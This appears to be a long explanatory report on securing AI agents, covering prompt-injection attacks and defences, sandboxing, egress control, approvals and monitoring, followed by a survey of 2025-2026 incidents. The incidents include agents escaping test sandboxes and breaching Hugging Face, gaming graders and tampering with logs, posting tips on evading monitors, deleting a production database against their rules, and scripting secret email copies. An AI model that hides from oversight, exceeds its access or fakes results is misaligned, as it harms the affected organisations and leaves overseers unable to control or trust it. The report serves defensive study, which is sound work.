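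Tests support his doubts. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tried to break 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against users seeking forbidden answers. Most of the papers proposing these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, more than 90 per cent succeeded against most of the 12. On a selection of the tasks, an automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human testers between them succeeded on every task.

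Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attacks plenty of computing power, so an ordinary criminal would probably do worse. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. Their results mainly show that a defence's success against a fixed list of old attacks is weak evidence that it will stop new ones.

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. Real attackers seldom know this much, so the researchers treat their figures as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

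In nearly all the scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to give the user no hint of the attack. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. A hidden instruction makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Any email assistant is allowed to mark messages as read, so a list of forbidden actions would hardly have helped.

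Attack success rates vary widely between tests. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark with 40 tasks, found that 19.6 per cent of attacks succeeded on average. Attacks also made agents less useful. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, completed 77.5 per cent of tasks when there was no attack and 62.6 per cent when an attacker had planted instructions.

Newer models resist hijacking better. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1 per cent of the time on a single attempt, and 5 to 6 per cent of the time when they made 100 attempts and adapted as they went. Sending an email costs almost nothing, so a criminal could make 100 attempts on each of 1,000 companies. If the benchmark rates held in practice, that criminal would hijack 50 to 60 agents.

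Willison (2025), a software developer, argues that a fix that works 99 per cent of the time is not good enough. Separating commands from text stops SQL injection completely when programmers do it correctly, and he wants the same standard for AI agents. As with other controls, the value of a 99 per cent fix depends largely on whether attackers can retry, and here they can also reuse what works. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so companies that use the same model may all be vulnerable to the same text.

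### Planning before reading

A designer can block some of these attacks outright by changing what the model reads. CaMeL, a design published in 2025 by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, splits the work between two language models. One sees the user's request and a description of the available tools, but no outside content, and writes a short program that lists the steps. The other reads the outside content, for example to summarise an email, but cannot use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks each step against the company's rules before running it.

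Suppose a user asks for a summary of today's customer emails to go to a manager. The program reads the emails, has the second model summarise them and sends the summary to the manager. A hidden instruction in an email can corrupt the summary, but it cannot add a step that sends the emails elsewhere, because the program was complete before it read them. CaMeL is therefore a hard barrier against new actions, but it does not stop false information. If the user asks the agent to pay the invoice in an email, a forged invoice can still supply the wrong bank account unless a separate rule catches it.

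The protection can also fail when agents give each other work. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which each agent had CaMeL's protection. One agent included text from a database in its instructions to another. The second agent treated the text as a request from its user and followed an attacker's instruction hidden in it. The researchers fixed this by making agents send instructions and data separately.

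The researchers tested five models with 949 attacks each. On average, 12.9 per cent succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the improved version. Most of the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though they warn that stronger attacks might succeed.

On a separate set of industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The improved version lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance on an earlier benchmark as comparable to that of an unprotected agent, so the reduction depends heavily on the task.

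Much of the loss in performance comes from having to plan before reading. An agent can easily plan for "send my manager a summary" but not for "do whatever this customer asks". *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of such defences, found that most cannot support tasks where the next step depends on what the agent has just read. *ActGuard* (2026) reports that on one 2026 benchmark, CaMeL let no attacks through but completed no tasks under attack, while unprotected agents completed about 35 per cent. CaMeL is also slow. *AttriGuard* (2026) measured 165 seconds per task with it and 11.5 without. Both papers propose rival defences, which gave the researchers a reason to show CaMeL at a disadvantage, but Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom helped to design CaMeL, also found a substantial loss in performance.

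### Permissions, sandboxes and ways out

Companies can also limit what a hijacked agent can do by giving it narrow permissions, which block some actions entirely and reduce the damage from others. Clinton advises a company that fears losing its production database to remove the delete function from the agent's tools. This works only if no other tool can do the same thing, and he warns that an agent with an engineer's browser or command line may be able to use it to delete the database. The software also has to check permissions on every request. If it checks them only when the agent starts, an attacker can keep using an approval that should have lapsed.

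David C recommends that an agent reading outside content have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. A stranger who emails a company cannot look through its customer files, so an agent shouldn't be able to either while it reads that email.

A sandbox limits the damage an AI agent can do by blocking its access to everything outside. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, originally ran in a virtual machine on the user's computer and could access only the folders the user had chosen. A hijacked agent could still ruin the files in those folders, so users can allow it to read and change files but not delete them. Even then, it could overwrite a file with nonsense, so the organisation still needs earlier copies.

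Keeping credentials outside the sandbox prevents attackers from stealing them. The agent sends its request without a credential, and a separate program adds one on the way out. A hijacked agent can still misuse its access during the session, but the attacker can't take the credential and use it later.

Egress control limits where the agent can send data. In a test in February 2026, one of Anthropic's researchers tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work. Its setup steps included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and the agent sent the credentials 24 times. All 25 runs used the same well-made prompt, so the result does not show how often other such prompts would work. The model had little basis for refusing the instruction because it came from the model's own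 user. Blocking either the outside address or access to the credentials file would have stopped all 24 transfers.

Clinton calls a list of approved destinations the strongest control against prompt injection, because the agent then cannot send data to a destination that an attacker controls. But an outside researcher found an exception at Clinton's own company, Anthropic. A malicious file could make Claude Cowork upload a user's documents to the attacker's account on Anthropic's own service, which was on the approved list. The egress control checked the address but not the account. Anthropic now also checks that each request carries the token issued for that session.

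Anthropic had written its own program to enforce the list. The widely used isolation software underneath it held up, and the company advises others to be wary of security components they build themselves.

### Asking a person first

Requiring a person's approval blocks an action if the person refuses and delays it otherwise. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93 per cent of its requests, and concluded that people pay less attention the more requests they see. The figure alone doesn't prove this, because the approved requests may all have been harmless. A better test would plant harmful requests among the ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones users refuse. The conclusion is still plausible, given how analysts in the earlier experiment judged alarms after seeing mostly false ones.

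Anthropic first gave Claude Code a sandbox, a hard barrier within which it could work without asking permission. This removed 84 per cent of permission requests. The company later added an automatic mode, in which another AI model reviews each command. The reviewer catches about 83 per cent of actions that go further than the user wanted and blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless ones. If 10 of every 10,000 commands overstep, it stops about 8 of them along with 40 harmless commands, and lets 2 through. That is accurate enough to spare users many interruptions, but not to protect something an organisation can't risk losing.

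An approval prompt also protects only against actions that come after it. Researchers reported three flaws that let a malicious project run code on a developer's machine before Claude Code had asked whether to trust the project. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading the project's settings.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. They suggest requiring approval for system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting important records. An agent's request to delete a log should wait until a person has reviewed it.

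Approval is less urgent when an agent's actions are delayed or can be reversed. Holding an outgoing email for 15 minutes gives a protection time of 15 minutes, which the agent cannot shorten by working faster. Controls are usually judged by whether they make an attack impossible or only tedious. The hold only makes it tedious, but it works if somebody is watching. Reversibility limits the damage instead. A company can restore a deleted record if the system keeps it for 30 days, but it can't take back a customer list that has left the network.

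### Logs, revocation and the off switch

Logs help detect attacks and investigate them afterwards. Anthropic warns that after a hijacked agent has sent data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request, with no sign of the attack. This is true if the log records only actions. David C suggests also recording what the model read and wrote, which would let an investigator find the hidden instruction that hijacked the agent and check which other agents had read it. Such logs are large, and the company has to protect them because they contain private data. The agent should also have no way to change them.

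David C also expects attackers to need several tries, so failed requests to tools may give an early warning, though not of an attack that works the first time.

Isolation can make detection harder. The virtual machine that confined Claude Cowork's agent also blocked the monitoring software that companies run on their computers, so security teams could see that the machine was running but not what happened inside it. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, which it admits is not the same as live monitoring. A company may reasonably accept this when the agent can reach only one folder, but it would be a poor choice for an agent connected to the customer database.

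Revoking an agent's access and switching it off are forms of response. Claude Cowork's virtual machine gets a limited token for each session, which the company can cancel without locking out the user. An administrator can also disconnect every user's agent from outside systems at once, including in sessions already running. Clinton also advises planning narrower steps, such as stopping one group or turning off changes in one system, because people hesitate to use a switch that stops everybody's work. Short-lived credentials expire automatically, which helps when nobody has noticed a problem.

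None of this undoes what the agent has already done, and it may not remove the attacker's instructions. Many agents keep notes between sessions. If a hidden instruction gets into those notes, the agent reads it again every time it starts, even with a new token. Like Nevada's backdoor, the instruction survives a clean-up that removes only the obvious problem, so responders have to clear or restore the agent's memory before they turn the agent back on.

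### An agent that reads customers' email

Suppose a company receives 1,000 customer emails a day and sets up an agent to answer them. The agent can open or change any of 50,000 customer records and send email to anyone. It performs two actions a second, each of which opens or changes one record or sends one message.

Suppose an attacker sends an email containing a hidden instruction, and the agent follows it. Within a minute, the agent can open 119 records and send them all out in a single message. An alarm triggered when the agent opens a sixth record for the same email would sound after three seconds, 57 seconds before the message goes. An analyst who needs ten minutes to respond would be too late to stop it, unless the company holds outgoing messages for 15 minutes. The analyst would then have almost 16 minutes to cancel the message.

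Software could respond even faster by pausing work on that email as soon as the alarm sounds. Perhaps ten honest emails a day would also trigger the alarm, for example from firms with many accounts. These false alarms matter little if they only mean that a person answers those emails.

The company can reduce the risk further by removing access the agent doesn't need. Software outside the model could match each email to one customer, open only that customer's record and send the reply only to the address already in it. If an attacker forged a customer's address, the reply would still go to the real customer. The work is also regular enough to plan in advance, so a design like CaMeL would probably suit it.

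| Action | Possible in a minute without limits | What should raise an alarm | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open customer records | 120 records | A refused request for another customer's record | Only the record matched to the email |
| Send email | 120 messages | A refused attempt to write to another address | Only to the address on record, after 15 minutes |
| Change an address or bank details | 120 changes | Several requested changes within an hour | Wait for a person |
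| Delete a record | 120 deletions | Any attempt | No delete function |
| Keep notes for later | One instruction that returns every day | Any attempt to save text from an email | Empty memory for each email |

Three of these alarms come from hard barriers. An agent doing its job has little reason to request another customer's record or to delete a record, so a refused request is much better evidence of an attack than a burst of ordinary activity. Some refused requests will be innocent, such as when a customer asks about a relative's account.

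A person has to approve changes to addresses and bank details, because a criminal who changes them can redirect every later reply or refund. The person should confirm each change through the old contact details, since the email requesting it may be forged. If 40 emails a day need this check and each takes three minutes, the work takes two hours a day.

Clinton's default for a personal email agent that also uses web search results is stricter. The agent may only write drafts, and a person sends them. This suits an employee's own assistant, because the employee reads the drafts anyway. In this case, somebody would have to approve 1,000 replies a day, which would take nearly 17 hours at a minute each. The approver would soon stop reading carefully.

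Under these rules, a hijacked agent can still send false or insulting replies. The 15-minute hold lets the company cancel up to 1,800 of them if someone notices the first few in time.

### Too late, or survivable

Security Boulevard's *Controlling AI Agents* argues that detection can explain what an agent did but comes too late to prevent it, because the agent has finished the action by the time an alert appears, and the consequences have spread by the time anyone reads it. The article is a practitioner's opinion without data. Its argument is right for a single irreversible action that the agent may take without waiting, but wrong for the email agent with a held outbox, because holding the emails gives the company time to respond before they are sent.

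The other view, also found in Anthropic's zero-trust guidance, is that organisations should "assume breach" for agents too and aim to be able to survive a hijacking. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

An organisation that has made a compromise survivable still needs to detect it, because small losses add up. Suppose a limit lets a hijacked agent leak only one record per email, and an attacker manages 20 emails a day. After 60 days the attacker has 1,200 records, as many as an unrestricted agent could open in ten minutes. The defender has two months to notice instead of ten minutes. Even two months might be too short if the company contains a hijacked agent as slowly as the organisations in Ponemon's study contained insider incidents.

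Even a fast response can't undo some losses, such as the leak of a trade secret. David C says that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners go further and advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, which would rule out the email agent.

Anthropic is much less cautious. It now routinely gives agents enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier, and argues that the disadvantages of not using agents have grown. It has a commercial interest in this view because it sells agents, but it has also published its own failures in more detail than a sales document would need.

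Clinton adds that a ban is also risky, because employees who can't get an approved agent connect their own, leaving the company with no logs and no way to turn those agents off. He gives no figures for how often this happens, but a company that bans agents still needs egress control and a way to find out which outside programs its employees have connected to their accounts.

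## Incidents involving AI agents in 2025 and 2026

Few companies have published what went wrong with an AI agent, and the best-documented cases come from AI developers. In ordinary business use, agents have mostly done harm with access that should already have been removed. The incidents at AI developers were more serious: their own agents broke into other organisations during tests, and in several cases the developer took weeks to find out.

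### Ordinary business use

The biggest of the business cases involved Drift, a chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft. Drift answers visitors to a company's website and saves what they write in the company's customer database, using access tokens that let it log in without a password. Attackers stole tokens from Drift and, without having to fool an AI model, used them in August 2025 to copy data from the Salesforce databases of hundreds of companies. The thefts began by 8 August, and Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August.

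Access control failed here because the databases accepted anyone who presented a valid token. Cancelling the tokens closed that route, but the attackers had searched the copied data for passwords and keys, so each customer also had to replace any that its staff had typed into a support record. On 28 August Google's investigators told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as stolen, including those for other services. Salesloft also learned that the attackers had been in its code repositories between March and June. The response took 12 days from the first theft of customer data, or about five months from March.

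In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which reads a user's email and documents. A single malicious email could make Copilot send some of their contents to an attacker without the user clicking anything. The email could get past both the filter for hidden instructions and the limits on outgoing data. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers by May and said that no customer had been affected. That is probably true, but a successful theft would have looked much like Copilot's normal work, and anyone else who knew of the flaw could have used it during the about four months before the fix.

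A coding agent running Claude 4.6 deleted a company's production database and its backups in nine seconds while trying to fix a technical error, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 Seconds* (2026). Fast detection would not have helped, since no analyst can respond that quickly. The agent had rules against such actions, and afterwards it wrote that it had "violated every principle" it was given. Backups that the agent could not access would have saved the data.

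Smaller cases follow the same pattern. The Australian Signals Directorate, the Australian intelligence agency responsible for cyber security, describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user earlier than the rules allowed (ASD, 2026). The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put them back.

In November 2026 the security company NewCore reported that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents had tried 31 times in five days to get into its employees' email, calendars and other accounts. *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, from the Daily Caller News Foundation, reports that one owner told the bot four times not to act on its own, and that the next morning it tried every app it had ever been connected to. None of the attempts reached any company data, so the company lost nothing by taking five days to deal with them. NewCore sells security for AI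 agents and so benefits from such stories, but this one mostly describes a defence that worked.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents in sandboxes without direct internet access, and switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents looked for the answers instead of solving the tasks. They escaped the sandboxes through a shared server that supplied software packages, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, because they expected to find answers there.

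The limit on network access failed. OpenAI had blocked the agents' direct route to the internet, but they could reach a server that was connected to it. The isolation therefore depended on that server having no flaws.

OpenAI's monitoring detected the intrusion quickly, but the alert did not lead to containment. Agents took administrator control of the package server on 26 June, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Responders expect to see hacking in a test of hacking skill, so a real escape looks much like the benign triggers that analysts learn to dismiss.

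A second alert came on 5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed the server. This time responders found the takeover, took the server offline and cancelled the agents' credentials the same day. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July with tighter limits. By 8 July agents had reached the internet again, through a flaw nobody had known about.

Even earlier, around 26 May, an internal team had seen agents leaving each other messages on the server and using the internet without permission, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know how important the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July, about 55 days after the team first saw this activity and 23 days after the first alert.

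Hugging Face was quicker. The agents first ran code on one of its production servers on 11 July and had administrator access to groups of servers less than 13 hours later. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July, according to a blog post by Dubach that summarises the company's report. On 16 July it disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent without knowing whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

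The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had stopped them. Investigators following up a third alert had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored.

Two days is fast compared with Mandiant's median of 14 days, but the agents still did serious damage, running code on 41 servers and copying four private code repositories. A team that had removed them within 12 hours of their first running code would probably have kept them from gaining their widest access. Clean-up took longer than containment. California's attorney general alleges that Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks on repairs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026).

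OpenAI let outsiders examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt (2026) summarises the findings and reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every task, and they then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it, including by tampering with logs.

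According to OpenAI, the tampering never altered the logs its graders and monitors rely on. Investigators later used those logs to reconstruct the attack almost hour by hour. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* quotes Zack Korman, who runs an AI security firm, as saying that OpenAI "had all the logs but still didn't catch any of this". That is too harsh, since OpenAI's tools raised an alert one day after the first takeover, but OpenAI had nobody who would stop a test because of that alert.

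### Removing what the agents left behind

On 20 July OpenAI's responders deleted 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages, and began rebuilding the affected systems. The day before, agents running a different model had found key material that the earlier agents had left on the package server, and used it to regain administrator control without breaking in again.

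OpenAI also had to deal with the models themselves. The research model was partly trained while agents were using the message board and reaching the internet. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more frequent as training continued. Rebuilding the server would not have changed what the model had learned, so the same behaviour would have recurred on a clean copy.

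OpenAI reported that it had shut down all workloads using that family of models by 23 July. On 25 July it stopped training and running the research model and others derived from it. On 29 July it found one more saved version still running and shut that down too. As far as OpenAI could tell, complete removal took nine days from when it recognised the agents as its own.

The search for other incidents took much longer. The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, which it expected to take months. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September. Until the review is complete, nobody can say whether the July clean-up dealt with everything the agents had left on other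 people's systems.

### Medicare files, a wiki and three other organisations

An OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least 44 days later. It then waited at least ten more days before telling the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

The AI Incident Database describes the target as a Medicare statistics portal and says that the agent was doing a research task. ITPro calls it a national healthcare database, which is probably an overstatement and may suggest patient records to a reader. The portal gave out files it should have kept private, and no restriction prevented the agent from requesting them. By August the agent's activity had ended, so a response could no longer stop it. OpenAI has said of its incidents in general that, in retrospect, some models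 lacked the ideal restrictions.

Other agents used DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German-language programming wiki, as a message board for about two months. Fortune (2026) reports that independent researchers calling themselves the Nightingale collective found more than 15,000 edits by agents, many of them tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The wiki's moderators noticed the activity first and began deleting pages in June, but an agent posted a workaround on a backup page. Deleting pages only slowed the agents, and the volunteers could not keep up with software that ran without rest. Only the company running the agents could shut them down.

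Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). The earliest breach happened in April, 91 to 120 days before the disclosure. Anthropic blamed misconfigured security tests (Anadolu Agency, July 2026). The announcement came nine days after OpenAI's, and Anthropic may have found some of the breaches only because OpenAI's case prompted it to check old tests.

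### A run stopped in September

OpenAI reacted faster in the autumn. The Press Trust of India reported in September that an agent in a training run had got past a filter on outgoing network requests on the 20th of that month. OpenAI noticed this itself and stopped the run. By 25 September it had announced a pause in training and evaluating its most capable models. The public therefore heard about this escape within five days, compared with 84 days for the Australian government in the Medicare case.

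It is less clear whether OpenAI fixed the cause. The company promised to resume work only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. California alleges that work had resumed by 1 October, after a pause of just five days. That can be long enough to close one known gap in a filter, but not to find every similar gap. After the July attack, OpenAI had needed nine days just to shut down every version of the models responsible.

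| Case | Began | Noticed | Stopped | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift tokens | By 8 August 2025 | By 20 August, by Salesloft | 20 August | Google widened its warning on 28 August |
| EchoLeak | No known attack | January 2025, by researchers | Fixed by May 2025 | Customers had nothing to install |
| Deleted database | Reported 5 May 2026 | After the deletion | Over in 9 seconds | The backups were gone too |
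| Medicare files | 18 June 2026 | August, by OpenAI | Already over | OpenAI told the government on 10 September |
| OpenAI's package server | 26 June 2026 | 27 June, by OpenAI's monitoring | 5 July | Agents reached the internet again by 8 July |
| Hugging Face's servers | 11 July 2026 | By 13 July, by Hugging Face | 13 July | OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July |
| OpenAI's wider network | 19 July 2026 | 19 July, by OpenAI's monitoring | From 20 July | OpenAI shut down the last model version on 29 July |
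| Anthropic's tests | April 2026 | By 30 July, by Anthropic | By 30 July | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July |
| OpenAI's training run | 20 September 2026 | By 25 September, by OpenAI | By 25 September | Work resumed by 1 October, according to California |

OpenAI's monitoring detected attacks on its own network within a day, but OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents were inside Hugging Face's production servers and more than six weeks to learn about the Medicare files. Most companies are in a similar position, because they buy monitoring tools to detect people breaking into their own systems. When an agent harms somebody else, its traffic goes outwards, often to ordinary websites, and the tools that might detect the harm belong to the victim.

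### Tens of thousands of incidents

In September 2026, Mills reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to unnamed sources. They used "incident" to mean a case in which a model did something an outside evaluator would consider problematic, in internal tests or in real use. The figure included failed attempts and tests in which staff deliberately tried to make a model misbehave, and most of the incidents were not known to have harmed anyone.

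ITPro later wrote that the companies could be investigating tens of thousands of "security breaches", a much more serious claim than the one Mills had reported. A large total is also less surprising given that the companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. In one set of Anthropic's tests, where the task was impossible without escaping the sandbox, the model tried to escape 1.5 per cent of the time. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 incidents, even if the model never broke into anything.

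Other counts are smaller and measure different things. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases in which developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, California alleged that OpenAI had lost control of its agents at least 80 times and had made only 27 of the cases public. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI denied that it systematically neglects safety and said that every large developer faces such risks. No court has yet tested the figure of 80, but if it is right, about two-thirds of the known cases were still unpublished more than three months after the Hugging Face disclosure.

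In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical, and did not discover or disclose them until months afterwards (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

An agent described on 18 November had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. OpenAI thought training the model to resist prompt injection might have caused this, but was unsure (Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*). If so, a measure meant to prevent one kind of attack produced a new behaviour that somebody then had to detect.

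### How far the cases generalise

One of the nine cases in the table is a flaw that nobody is known to have exploited. The cases show that agents can get out of a sandbox and that a response can fail after a correct alert. They don't show how often either happens, because nobody has published how many agents did similar work without incident or how many attempts a barrier stopped.

Most of the evidence also comes from the companies responsible. OpenAI published its September reports under its own disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*), so it decides what counts as an incident and when to report it. Developers that publish nothing look safer than OpenAI and Anthropic but may not be. In late November, for example, Reuters reported from Meta's internal posts that the company's Muse agent had read an employee's private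 Signal messages. Meta described this as an isolated incident.

METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases. In November OpenAI agreed to give METR and three other organisations access to its internal models and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI can withhold some material for security or intellectual property reasons.

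Several of the most serious cases happened in security tests with safeguards switched off, so they are a poor guide to what a customer's agent would do. OpenAI later found that its standard product instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack the test infrastructure, and that a second model reviewing each action would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These are OpenAI's own preliminary results, and it knew what to look for. The 898 tasks were also unusual, because they included 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board.

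But the agent that tried hardest to reach the internet in May had to complete a spreadsheet from files it could not open, and any employee might accidentally give an agent an impossible task like that. The deleted database, the gym booking and the attempts on NewCore's accounts all happened in ordinary products with their usual safeguards. These incidents did far less damage than the attack on Hugging Face, perhaps because the agents were less persistent or had less time.

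Large American banks have responded to the cases, although no such incident has affected a bank so far. Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that several are separating their agents from critical systems, keeping passwords and activity records out of the agents' reach, and preparing to keep working if they have to switch an agent off. Some also limit how long an agent may run. OpenAI's data give some support for time limits, because its agents were more likely to start probing their sandbox the longer they worked on a task.
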